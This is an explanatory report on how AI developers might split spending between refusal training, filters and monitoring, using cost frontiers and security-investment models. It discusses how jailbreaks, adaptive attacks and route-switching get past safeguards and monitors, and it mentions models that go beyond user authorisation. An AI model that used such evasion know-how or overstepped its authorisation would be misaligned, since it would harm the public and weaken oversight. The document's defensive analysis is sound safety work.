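# Dividing AI safety spending among model, deployment and monitoring safeguards when costs are uncertain

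## The spending choice and the frontier of cost against attack success

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards to make the models harder to use for harm, such as breaking into computer networks or planning a biological attack. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, put filters and access limits around it, or monitor its use and respond to misuse. Each safeguard takes money, computing power, staff and time that the developer could have spent on the others or on making the model more useful. No single safeguard stops every attack, so developers combine several, which security engineers call defence in depth, and they have to decide how much to spend on each.

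A Pareto frontier is a standard tool for choices of this kind. The developer lists the sets of safeguards it could buy together, called portfolios, and estimates what each would cost and what share of attacks would still succeed against it. It then removes every portfolio for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining portfolios form the frontier, along which the developer can lower attack success only by paying more. The frontier shows the cost of each further reduction, though it is no more accurate than the estimates behind it, and the developer still has to decide how much safety is enough.

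### Three kinds of safeguard

A model-level safeguard is a change to the model itself. The usual example is refusal training, in which the developer collects or generates requests for harmful help, including disguised ones, and trains the model to refuse them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's refusals. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The developer does this work before release, and the result is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, wherever the model runs.

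A deployment-level safeguard is a check or limit around the running model that acts during a request. The most common is a filter, a separate classifier that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and it built on those filters for Astra. Access tiers are also deployment-level safeguards. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later.

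Monitoring safeguards involve watching how people use a model and responding, mostly after a request has been made. Software or staff review stored conversations and close accounts that are being used to prepare an attack. This can't take back answers already sent, but it stops the account from getting more. Monitoring matters most for attacks that can't be recognised from a single message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires must touch to start the engine. A filter that reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to block either question.

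The safeguard categories overlap. OpenAI runs what it calls misalignment monitoring on Astra, in which classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised. The system watches use, as a monitoring safeguard does, and blocks in the middle of a task, as a filter does. It mainly guards against a model that oversteps its instructions without a malicious user involved, so the rate of successful attacks measures only part of its value.

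The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* classifies safeguards differently, sorting 831 measures from 13 earlier frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. It puts input and output filters in the same subcategory as adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it), and puts access rules and usage monitoring under operational processes. The split by timing is more useful for a spending decision because the three kinds of safeguard use different resources at different times. The right mix also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is still in training, when the company knows least about the model's behaviour, and giving more weight to the model's own training and to system-level controls as access widens.

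A company that publishes its model's weights cannot force anyone to run its filters and sees little of what people do with the copies, so most of its safety spending has to go into the model itself. That protection may not last. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid attempts to make a model unlearn harmful knowledge.

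### What a portfolio costs

Defender cost means everything that a portfolio uses up, including legitimate use that the safeguards prevent. It has at least six parts.

| Part of the cost | Counted in | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| One-off training | computing hours, staff time | new model versions, new kinds of attack |
| Computing per request | share of the cost of running the model | traffic |
| False refusals | legitimate requests blocked | legitimate traffic |
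| Waiting time | seconds or hours per task | traffic, tasks that need approval |
| Staff | people | alerts, incidents, new attacks |
| Delayed release | weeks | tests and fixes required before launch |

Training is a one-off cost only for a given version of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing game of cat and mouse, in which developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it and attackers keep finding new failures. Filtering the training data is also expensive at the scale of modern datasets, and filtering errors can lower the quality of the remaining data.

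Computing per request is the easiest part of the cost to estimate. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate for the monitoring it introduced that summer. For Astra, OpenAI added monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model calls the computing cost of this monitoring significant but gives no figure.

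A false refusal is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks could slow, pause or stop lawful work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. False refusals can increase when a developer combines safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested jailbreak defences for language models one at a time and then together. The single tests implied that the combined defences would wrongly refuse 0.60 of legitimate requests, but the measured rate was 0.83, and few customers would accept either rate.

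Safety can, however, improve without more false refusals. OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. If that holds outside the company's own evaluations, better training improved the whole frontier rather than just moving the model to a stricter point on the old one.

The time lost when the misalignment monitor interrupts a task depends on what the user is doing. Someone at a keyboard loses a few seconds, but a company that left an agent running overnight may lose the night's work. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before work continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops.

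Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model gives an idea of how much staff time and delay safety work can involve. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models, so the company gave up the work they would otherwise have done there. Training was delayed by at least six weeks, which chief executive Dario Amodei called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

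Hardware can stay in use during a delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments in August 2026, the allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI therefore gave up time on its most advanced model, a loss that would not appear on an electricity or hardware bill. Both companies were also securing model weights or training systems, so we cannot work out from these episodes how long a filter or a round of refusal training would delay a model.

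These parts have no natural unit in common. One way to add them up for a given period is

C = K + n(c + rv + tw) + dL

where K is the fixed spending on training and staff, and n is the number of requests. For the average request, c is the extra computing, r the share of requests that the safeguards wrongly block, and t the added wait. The remaining terms are d, the weeks of delay, and three exchange rates: v is the loss from one wrongly blocked request, w the loss from a unit of waiting, and L the loss from a week's delay. Suppliers quote prices for computing. Nobody quotes a price for v, w or L, and the developer has to judge them, knowing that part of the loss falls on its users and never appears in its accounts.

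The formula also shows why developers with different numbers of users can rank the same safeguards differently. Refusal training adds mainly to K and costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million, while the computing cost of a filter rises with n. A developer that distrusts its exchange rates can keep the costs separate and compare portfolios on each cost and on attack success. This rules out fewer portfolios, because a rival has to match a portfolio on every measure to eliminate it.

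### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under a stated test. A rate of 0.30 means 30 attempts in 100 worked. The same safeguard can produce very different rates, depending on who attacks and how testers count.

Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have a success rate of about 0.07, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. The same defence could therefore appear as 0.5 in a table that counts ten attempts and as 0.07 in a table that counts one. The 0.07 is only illustrative, because attackers learn from their failures and real attempts are therefore not independent.

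The choice of attacks also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that the company produced by having other models attack earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that those earlier models do badly on the set because the attackers built the prompts to beat them. Part of any gap between an old model and a new one on such a set therefore comes from how the testers chose the prompts. As precautions, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, and ran a second test with attackers that hold a conversation and adjust to the model's answers. In the second test, a model facing a budget of n attacks passes only if it withstands all n. Both tests leave out the filters that surround the model in service, so they measure only the model-level safeguard.

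An adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the safeguards in place, can succeed far more often than tests with a fixed list of prompts suggest. A different attack method can also succeed more often, even without adaptation. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a guard classifier cut the success rate of a genetic attack, which breeds better prompts from earlier ones, from 0.74 to 0.03. A second family of attacks had a success rate of 0.19 against the same classifier, with only one thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who knew only the first result would underestimate the second family's success rate by a factor of about six.

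The software around the model also changes the result. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) compares agent frameworks, the programs that give a language model its tools and feed it messages. The same model refused 69.33 percent of malicious requests in the hermes framework and 35.00 percent in openclaw. In another case from the paper, the model's own defences failed every time, but no attack succeeded because a later layer blocked the actions. Testers would have recorded an attack success rate of 1 if they counted the model's compliance and 0 if they counted completed attacks.

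All portfolios on a frontier should face the same attackers, with the same number of tries and the same definition of success. An attempt should cover the whole campaign, from the first request to the attacker's final goal, rather than a single prompt. Closing an account cannot undo a prompt that has already worked, so counting single prompts would show no benefit from monitoring. Even a well-measured success rate leaves out how many people attack and how much damage each success does, so estimates of expected harm are needed to account for both.

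### A worked example

Suppose a developer can buy three safeguards. All the figures here are invented, and the costs are in units that combine the six parts above. With no safeguards, 0.80 of attack campaigns succeed. Refusal training, T, costs 3 and lets through 0.5 of the attacks that reach it. A filter, F, costs 5 and lets through 0.2. Monitoring, M, costs 4 and lets through 0.4.

Suppose also that the safeguards fail independently, so that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The developer can then multiply, so attack success with T and F together is 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks (correlated failure), the true figure will be higher.

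| Portfolio (all figures invented) | Cost | Attack success | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | yes |
| T | 3 | 0.40 | yes |
| M | 4 | 0.32 | yes |
| F | 5 | 0.16 | yes |
| T+M | 7 | 0.16 | no |
| T+F | 8 | 0.08 | yes |
| F+M | 9 | 0.064 | yes |
| T+F+M | 12 | 0.032 | yes |

One portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and attack success and better on one of them. F dominates T+M because both leave attack success at 0.16, but F costs 5 and T+M costs 7, so no developer who believes these numbers should buy T+M. The seven portfolios other than T+M make up the frontier. Along it, attack success falls from 0.80 to 0.16 over the first 5 units of cost, but only from 0.16 to 0.032 over the last 7.

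Computer security researchers have used the same idea with a different measure of the attacker's difficulty. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, compare the defender's cost with the cost of the cheapest attack that still works. In one small example, an attacker has two routes in, costing 5 and 10, which the defender can close for 4 and 8 respectively. Closing only the expensive route costs the defender 8 but still lets the attacker in for 5, the same as if the defender had spent nothing, so that option is not on the frontier. The frontier consists of doing nothing, closing the cheap route for 4, and closing both for 12. In their model, the defender moves first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of the defences. The invented example above is more favourable to the defender because its attackers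 do not change their methods.

The marginal return of a safeguard is the fall in attack success per unit of cost, and it depends on which safeguards the developer already has. Once F is in place, adding T lowers attack success by 0.08 for 3 units, or about 0.027 per unit. Adding M lowers it by 0.096 for 4 units, or 0.024 per unit, so T is a slightly better next purchase. Both returns are far lower than they would have been at the start (0.133 per unit for T and 0.12 for M), because F already stops most of the attacks that T and M would have caught.

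Comparing whole portfolios is more reliable than buying the safeguard with the highest marginal return, then the next highest, until the money runs out. With these invented figures, T has the best return at the start, ahead of F at 0.128, so a developer with 7 units who followed that rule would buy T first. The remaining 4 units are too few for F, so the developer would spend them on M and end up with T+M, the only portfolio in the table that nobody should choose. Three safeguards give only eight portfolios to compare, but the number doubles with each safeguard added, and Copae and colleagues show that in the worst case all of them can lie on the frontier.

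### Choosing a point on the frontier

A developer with a fixed budget buys the affordable portfolio with the lowest attack success. In the invented example, a budget of 4 buys M, a budget of 7 buys F with 2 units left over, and a budget of 8 buys T+F. This approach suits resources that are fixed in the short term, such as the number of trained reviewers or the processors available this quarter. Its weakness is that the budget is set outside the method, and the method does not test whether it is too small.

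The developer can also reverse this approach by setting a ceiling on attack success and looking for the cheapest portfolio that stays under it. OpenAI justified releasing Astra in roughly this way, judging that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough under its own safety framework. In the invented example, a ceiling of 0.10 again gives T+F.

Alternatively, the developer can set a price of harm, P, which is the number of cost units it would pay to lower attack success from 1 to 0. It then chooses the portfolio with the lowest total of cost plus P times attack success. At an invented price of 60, T+F has the lowest total of the eight portfolios, at 8 + 60 × 0.08 = 12.8. F+M comes to 12.84, all three safeguards together come to 13.92, and F alone comes to 5 + 60 × 0.16 = 14.6.

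Comparing marginal returns gives the same answer. At a price of 60, an extra safeguard is worth buying if it lowers attack success by more than 1/60, or about 0.017, per unit of cost. Adding T to F is worthwhile because it lowers attack success by 0.027 per unit. Adding M to T+F lowers it by only 0.048 for 4 units, or 0.012 per unit, which is too little to justify the cost.

With these invented figures, buying nothing is best below a price of 7.5, T is best from there to about 8.3, F up to 37.5, T+F up to 62.5, F+M up to 93.75, and all three above that. F is best over a wide range, so a developer whose price is near 20 hardly needs to refine it. At 60, T+F is best, but a price of 63 would favour F+M, and a small error in one of the other inputs might too.

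M on its own never appears in that sequence, although it is on the frontier and is the best purchase for a budget of exactly 4. M is better than T only at prices above 12.5 and better than F only at prices below 6.25, so no price makes it better than both. On a graph of cost against attack success, the straight line from T to F passes through 0.28 at a cost of 4, and M lies above it at 0.32. Minimising cost plus price times attack success can select only portfolios that have no straight line between two others passing beneath them.

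The developer may not be able to achieve the points on the line between T and F. Reaching the midpoint would mean protecting half the traffic with T and half with F, and attackers who could tell the halves apart would all target the weaker one. So M is the correct choice for a developer that cannot spend more than 4. The developer should first check that this limit is firm, because one more unit would buy F and cut attack success from 0.32 to 0.16.

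## Formal models of how to split a security budget

Researchers have built formal models of how much to spend on security in total and how to divide the money. Each model derives its advice from an assumed response curve, which describes how far the chance of harm falls as spending rises. The 2026 papers in this section are preprints, and those with numerical examples use illustrative figures instead of measurements. These papers are useful mainly for showing which facts a developer would need before deciding how to spend its budget.

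### How much to spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002) modelled a firm with one set of information to protect. The firm knows how much a breach would cost and how likely one is without additional spending, a probability they called its vulnerability. Spending an amount z lowers that probability according to a breach function, with each additional unit of money reducing it by less than the one before. The firm chooses z to minimise the sum of its spending and the remaining expected loss.

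Gordon and Loeb studied two families of breach function, u/(αz + 1)^β and u^(αz + 1), where u is the initial vulnerability, z is the amount spent, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. They proved that for both families, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss with no spending.

Suppose a breach would cost 60 and the initial vulnerability is 0.8, so the expected loss with no spending is 48. These figures match the price of harm and the starting attack success in the invented example of three safeguards. In the first family with both constants set to 1, the breach probability is 0.8/(z + 1). One more unit of spending then saves about 48/(z + 1)², and the firm should keep spending until that saving falls to 1. This happens when z + 1 is the square root of 48, so z is about 5.9, or 12 percent of the original expected loss. At that point the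 breach probability is about 0.12, and spending and remaining expected loss total 12.9.

With this curve, doubling the cost of a breach to 120 raises the optimal budget only to 8.8, so a developer can misjudge the loss by a factor of two and still choose a budget that is roughly right. In the second family, u^(αz + 1) hardly falls as z rises when u is close to 1, so the firm should spend nothing on its most vulnerable information and protect moderately vulnerable information instead. By the same reasoning, a developer would spend nothing on further refusal training for a model that nearly every jailbreak defeats, if that training had as little effect as this curve implies.

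The 37 percent bound does not hold for every breach function. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) constructs a case in which the best spending reaches 50 percent of the expected loss without any spending, and shows that slightly looser conditions let it approach 100 percent. Suppose that, in the case above, the breach probability instead falls in an almost straight line, from 0.8 with no spending to nearly zero at 40 units. Each unit spent reduces the expected loss by about 1.2 units, so the firm should spend almost 40 units, or 83 percent of the initial expected loss.

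Yuliy Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, proved that the bound holds when the breach function is log-convex, which means that each further unit of spending removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the unit before. A short proof follows. Let E be the expected loss with no spending, z the optimal spending, and q the fraction of E that remains at z. At z, one more unit saves exactly what it costs, so the remaining risk is falling at a proportional rate of 1/(Eq) per unit. Under log-convexity, the average rate up to that point was at least as high, so ln(1/q)/z ≥ 1/(Eq). Rearranging gives z ≤ E × q ln(1/q), and q ln(1/q) is never more than 1/e, so z ≤ E/e.

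The almost straight line does not meet this condition because the last units of spending remove a much larger share of the remaining risk than the first. Some AI safeguards may behave similarly. If a monitoring team works only office hours, attackers can act at night, so the hires that complete round-the-clock cover may achieve more than the first hires. A developer should look for thresholds like this before treating 37 percent as a ceiling.

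*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a preprint textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), applies Gordon and Loeb's model to controls on what AI agents may do. The firm in the model counts only its own losses, but much of the harm from AI misuse falls on other people. If the developer in the example bore only a quarter of the loss, it would spend about 2.5 units instead of 5.9, and the breach probability would be 0.23 instead of 0.12.

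Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find the same problem among connected financial firms. The preliminary paper is by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names. In their model, each firm protects itself against damage that could spread back to it, but ignores damage it could pass to others. In an illustrative network of 200 firms, requiring firms to adopt the level of prevention that was best for the whole group cut expected harm by 39.1 percent.

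### Layers and routes

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether an attacker has to defeat every safeguard or can bypass some of them. Attack-defence trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, show the difference. Copae and colleagues give the example of an attacker who needs both login credentials and a decryption key to get a user's data, so blocking either one stops the attack. But the attacker can get the credentials in any of four ways: by blackmailing the user, phishing, exploiting a software flaw or exploiting weak access controls.

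The defender can respond to individual steps. Training users blocks phishing, and regular software updates block both the software flaw and the access-control route, unless the attacker first disables the updates by hijacking the system that directs computers to internet addresses. The example has no countermeasure to blackmail, so an attacker willing to use it can still get the credentials despite training and updates, but protecting the key stops every version of the attack.

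In an invented example, a developer has a budget of 6 units to divide between safeguards A and B, and A is twice as productive. With a units of spending, A lets through 1/(1 + 2a) of the attacks that reach it, and with b units, B lets through 1/(1 + b). If every attack must get past both safeguards, and they fail independently, the attack success rate is the product of the two fractions. If each safeguard guards a separate route, an attacker who knows the defences takes the weaker route, and the success rate is the larger fraction.

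| Split of 6 units (invented figures) | Attack must defeat both | Attacker chooses a route |
|---|---|---|
| A 3.25, B 2.75 | 0.036 | 0.27 |
| A 2, B 4 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| A 6, B 0 | 0.077 | 1.00 |

When every attack meets both safeguards, the best split slightly favours A, the more productive one. If the attacker can choose which safeguard to face, B should get twice as much as A, because the developer has to reduce attack success to the same level on both routes. Spending nothing on B roughly doubles attack success if attacks must still get past A, but lets every attack through if B is the only safeguard on its route.

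AI developers face both situations. Someone using a model through the developer's own service encounters refusal training, an output filter and monitoring in sequence. They could instead use an access tier with lighter filters or a stolen copy of the model's weights. If either of these routes is easier, a frontier calculated for the main service alone will overstate the protection.

### Discovery and repair when the attacker responds

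*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models security as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender moves first by buying two capabilities, discovery and repair, and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. Discovery means finding and closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them, through automated testing or human red teams, who attack the system on the defender's behalf. Repair means ending a compromise after it has begun.

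An attacker and a defender race to find the same weakness. If the attacker finds weaknesses at rate s and the defender at rate m, the attacker finds it first with probability s/(s + m). A successful attacker profits until the defender repairs the damage, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. Faster repair therefore leaves the attacker less profit to cover the cost of searching.

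The attacker gives up completely when the product of the discovery and repair rates, mμ, reaches a threshold, θ. Doubling the repair rate therefore halves the discovery rate needed for deterrence. Below the threshold, the probability of compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ). The value of θ is the attacker's profit per unit of time multiplied by the search rate that one unit of effort produces, divided by the cost of that effort.

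Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender who can buy both discovery and repair with one who can buy only discovery. When attacks are cheap (θ = 32, with both defensive rates starting at 1), the defender with both options has a total cost (spending plus expected loss) of 4.10, compared with 6.57 for the other. Expected compromise time is 0.30, compared with 0.79. Majumdar and Chavan call this joint investment, but in this case the best choice puts all the extra money into repair. Their formulas give a compromise probability of 0.73 with faster repair and 0.79 without it, so most of the gain comes from ending compromises sooner.

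When attacks cost twice as much, the defender with both options spends money on both. The probability of compromise is then 0.58 for both defenders, but expected compromise time is 0.25 for the one who can buy repair and 0.58 for the other. Their attack success rates would be the same, so a developer that expects some attacks to continue for a while should measure how long attacks last as well as how often they occur.

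Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. With these inputs and cheap attacks, deterring attackers through discovery is worthwhile only if each unit of discovery costs 0.125 or less, but it costs 0.6. Repair is also too expensive to make deterrence worthwhile, so the defender does better to tolerate some attacks and limit the damage. As attacks become more expensive, θ falls and deterrence becomes worthwhile. Deterrence then costs 2.58 for the defender who can buy both capabilities and 3.40 for the one who can buy only discovery.

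The value of repair depends on the assumption that losses grow with the time a weakness stays open. This fits a jailbreak that thousands of people copy until the developer closes it, but not a single answer that gives a capable group the last piece of information it needed, because closing the weakness afterwards can't undo the damage. Majumdar and Chavan describe their inputs as illustrative, and their simulations draw on the model itself, so they check the algebra but are not evidence about real attackers.

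### When detection gets no money

Nagaraj and Lee reach a much harsher conclusion about monitoring. They separate ordinary harm, which a defender can detect and reverse, from catastrophic harm, which it can't. The defender has a budget B, spends S on detection and puts the rest into prevention. By prevention they mean removing a dangerous ability in advance, for example by revoking a credential or denying an AI agent the authority to make payments. Total risk in their Theorem 5.28 is

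b e^(−S) + λ(1 + δS) e^(−2(B − S))

where b is the ordinary harm with no detection, λ is the attacker's capability, and δ measures how far detection pushes attacks towards catastrophic harm. The 2 in the second exponent reflects two effects of prevention: it removes part of the dangerous ability, and it makes the rest a less attractive target.

Detection should get none of the budget once capability, λ, reaches b e^(2B)/(2 + δ), which is about 2.46 when b, B and δ are all 1. With those values, it is best to spend about a quarter of the budget on detection at a capability of 1. At 1.5 times the threshold, total risk is 1.50 if the whole budget goes to prevention and 2.65 if half goes to detection.

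δ rests on the assumption that the attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the defender can watch and one it can't. Better detection makes the watched route less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to the other. In Nagaraj and Lee's numerical case, raising detection spending from 0 to 4 increases the share of effort on the unwatched route from 0.14 to 0.998, and the harm through it from 0.15 to 0.40. Their attacker never gives up, unlike the one in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

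Deflection strengthens the result but isn't necessary for it. With δ at zero, there is still a threshold, at 3.69, because detection in this formula does nothing against catastrophic harm and takes money away from prevention. Budget size has a larger effect. With δ back at 1, doubling B raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, so the advice to abandon detection applies mainly to defenders whose budgets are small compared with the threat.

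Nagaraj and Lee's division between detection and prevention does not match the three kinds of AI safeguard. Filtering dangerous material out of training data and withholding a tool from an agent are both prevention, while reviewing conversations the next day is detection. An output filter relies on detection but can act before the user sees the answer, so it is closer to the hard limits on trading orders that Nagaraj and Lee count as prevention. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to justify cutting every safeguard that involves detection.

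Deflection is plausible when a determined attacker has alternatives. Someone who loses an account can open several more and split the requests between them, or switch to a model with published weights. Switching to another company's model would improve the first developer's figures without making the public safer. Casual misusers may be less committed and stop, in which case detection reduces the total number of attacks. Neither paper has data on how many attackers give up and how many move elsewhere.

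The assumption that detection can't reduce catastrophic harm fits an attack that does its damage in one step. It fits less well if the attacker needs weeks of help from a model, because monitoring may end the campaign before it succeeds. Nagaraj and Lee leave out this effect, but suppose detection also multiplied catastrophic harm by e^(−kS). With the other inputs still at 1, setting k to 1 makes detection half as effective as prevention per unit and raises the threshold from 2.46 to 3.69. The threshold disappears only when k reaches 3, which makes detection one and a half times as effective as prevention.

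So the case for putting prevention first still holds after a fair amount of adjustment to the model, but the case for spending nothing on detection is weaker because it also depends on whether λ is above or below the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee describe the attacker's capability as the most important and least settled input, but they do not estimate it for any real system.

### Spreading or concentrating the money

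Supporters of spreading the money point to diminishing returns. Suppose each of two layers lets through 1/(1 + z) of the attacks that reach it, where z is the spending on that layer. Spending 3 units on each layer lets 1 attack in 16 through, while spending all 6 on one layer lets 1 in 7 through. This advantage disappears if each unit spent on a layer removes the same share of the remaining attacks. In that case, the developer loses nothing by spending everything on the layer where that share is largest.

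Spreading the budget also protects against gaps that the developer doesn't know about. Majumdar and Chavan prove that continued testing will eventually lead to a fix for every attack on a finite list if each unfixed attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery in every round, fixes work, and later updates don't undo them. Automated tools, human red teams and incident reports miss different attacks, so a mixture can meet the first condition when no single method would. But if the developer spreads the effort too thinly, a method that could find a certain attack may never do so because it is used too rarely.

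In their budget model, by contrast, automated testing and human red teams add to the same discovery rate, so all the discovery money should go to whichever is cheaper per unit. This result follows because the model has only one weakness, which either method can find. A developer that expects the two methods to find different weaknesses has a reason to pay for both, even if one looks cheaper.

The argument for concentrating spending is that some harmful aims are much more common than others. In the preprint *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model attackers who hide a harmful aim behind a disguise such as role-play or metaphor. The attacker uses whichever disguise the defender guards least, so the defender should spread its effort evenly over the disguises. But the aims come from a fixed distribution that doesn't respond to the defences,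 so the defender should put all its effort into the most likely aim.

Suppose there are 100 disguises, and the defender can afford full protection against 50 pairs of aim and disguise. The most likely aim accounts for 40 percent of attacks. Spreading the protection evenly over the disguises for that aim would stop half of those attacks and none of the others, so 80 percent of all attacks would succeed. This result assumes that protection is proportional to effort and that work on one disguise doesn't help with another. It also assumes that attackers can't change their aims. If they could, they would switch to an unprotected one.

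Nagaraj and Lee would also concentrate spending, but on the targets where an attack would do the most damage. In their model, profit-seeking criminals prefer many small, poorly defended targets, while attackers who want disruption prefer a shared system that many firms depend on. In one illustrative case, attackers who want disruption switch to the shared system once 5 firms use it, while profit-seekers switch only once 36 do. Most recorded incidents come from profit-seekers, so a defender that divides its budget according to incident counts may leave the shared system underprotected.

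The disagreement is partly about severity. Wu and colleagues treat every successful attack as equally valuable to the attacker, or account for any difference in value through the frequencies. If they weighted each aim by its harm to victims, their defender might also choose to defend against a rare but catastrophic aim.

Shared weaknesses are another reason to concentrate spending. Majumdar and Chavan compare repairs that each fix one attack with repairs that fix a whole family of related attacks. By their formula, if 100 attacks fall into ten equal families and each round of testing tries one attack at random, fixing all of them takes about 519 rounds with single repairs and about 29 with family repairs. A developer may therefore gain more from thoroughly fixing one common cause than from making many small patches.

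Buying several copies of a safeguard does little about a weakness they share. Nagaraj and Lee consider N monitors whose errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their readings reduces the error variance to (1 − r)/N + r times that of a single monitor. With ten monitors and an invented correlation of 0.3, this ratio is 0.37, compared with 0.10 for independent monitors. Adding more copies cannot reduce it below 0.30. Monitors built differently could, but experiments are needed to show how much their failures differ.

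This argument depends largely on what attackers can change easily. They can reword a request or open a new account with little effort, so a developer should protect evenly against those variations. Changing the aim is often harder, since someone trying to make a pathogen has little use for help with credit card fraud. In that case, the developer can spend more on guarding against the aims with the highest expected harm. If it can't tell how easily attackers will switch, it needs a method for choosing under uncertainty, such as robust optimisation.

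### Harms with a price and harms with a limit

A single price of harm lets a developer trade safety against cost, but some harms may have no price that the developer can defend. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual preprint without experiments, proposes treating those harms differently from harms with a defensible price. Risk-adjusted deployment efficiency (RADE) is the value of the work that a system completes correctly, minus the cost of computing, retries, human review and expected harms that have a defensible price. These harms include mistaken refunds and wasted staff time.

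For other harms, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, the operator must keep the probability below a fixed limit. The operator first rules out any system that exceeds a limit, however useful, and then compares the net value of the rest. Abbas and colleagues say that a price for a harm is not defensible just because someone can put a number on it. They would set a limit by default when the harm falls on people who did not accept the risk. Much of the serious harm from AI misuse would belong in this group.

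They compare systems by value minus cost because the ratio of value to cost can favour systems that do very little. In their example, one system completes 20 percent of requests at 1 cent per request, and another completes 90 percent at 10 cents. If each completed request is worth a dollar, the ratios are 20 and 9, but the net values are 19 cents and 80 cents per request. Ranking safeguards by attacks blocked per unit of cost can mislead in a similar way, as in the invented example, where it led to choosing T+M.

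In that example, a hard limit of 0.05 on attack success rules out T+F, which the developer would choose if the price of harm were 60, and leaves only T+F+M. A developer that follows the limit therefore spends as if the price were at least 93.75. Abbas and colleagues would reply that the limit constrains what the developer may do to other people, and that the developer should not be free to drop it when safety becomes expensive.

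Limits also have a drawback. The net value excludes severe harms, so reducing them below the limit does not increase it. A portfolio that barely meets the limit will rank above one with a tenth of the risk if it costs slightly less. Abbas and colleagues allow a harm to have both a price and a limit if the price is defensible, but severe harms have only the limit, so the level at which it is set matters a great deal.

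Operators have an incentive to set loose limits and low prices for harm. Abbas and colleagues want regulators, independent reviewers or the communities at risk to take part in these decisions, and operators to publish their reasons. They also want the limits to hold for each affected group, since the average risk can be acceptable even when some people face a much higher one.

The developer may also be unable to afford any portfolio that meets the limit. In the invented example, no portfolio meets a limit of 0.05 on a budget of 8. The developer would then have to withhold the model, or at least the dangerous capability, until it found more money or a better safeguard.

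## Benchmark tests of what single safeguards cost and block

Formal models of security spending need figures for what each safeguard costs and how many attacks it stops. Researchers get some of these figures from benchmark tests, which compare a model's results on the same prompts with and without a safeguard. These tests are inexpensive to repeat. They give useful evidence on running costs and false refusals but much weaker evidence on attack success, because few include an attacker who adapts to the safeguard.

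### Eleven defences on six open models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 published jailbreak defences on six small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. All 11 are deployment-level safeguards, because they work around the running model and leave its weights alone. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into four families:

- Rule-based checks block requests that fail a fixed test. The only one in the study, PPL, looks for text that is statistically unusual, as machine-generated attack strings often are.
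- Output reflection inspects the answer before the user sees it, either with a separate safety model (LlamaGuard) or by asking the same model to review its own work (Self-Exam).
- Input reflection and alignment adds instructions or an extra step before the model answers. Self-Defend, one of six defences in this family, makes the model examine the request for harm first.
- Perturbation and multi-round defences alter the wording of a request. SmoothLLM does this several times and generates an answer each time.

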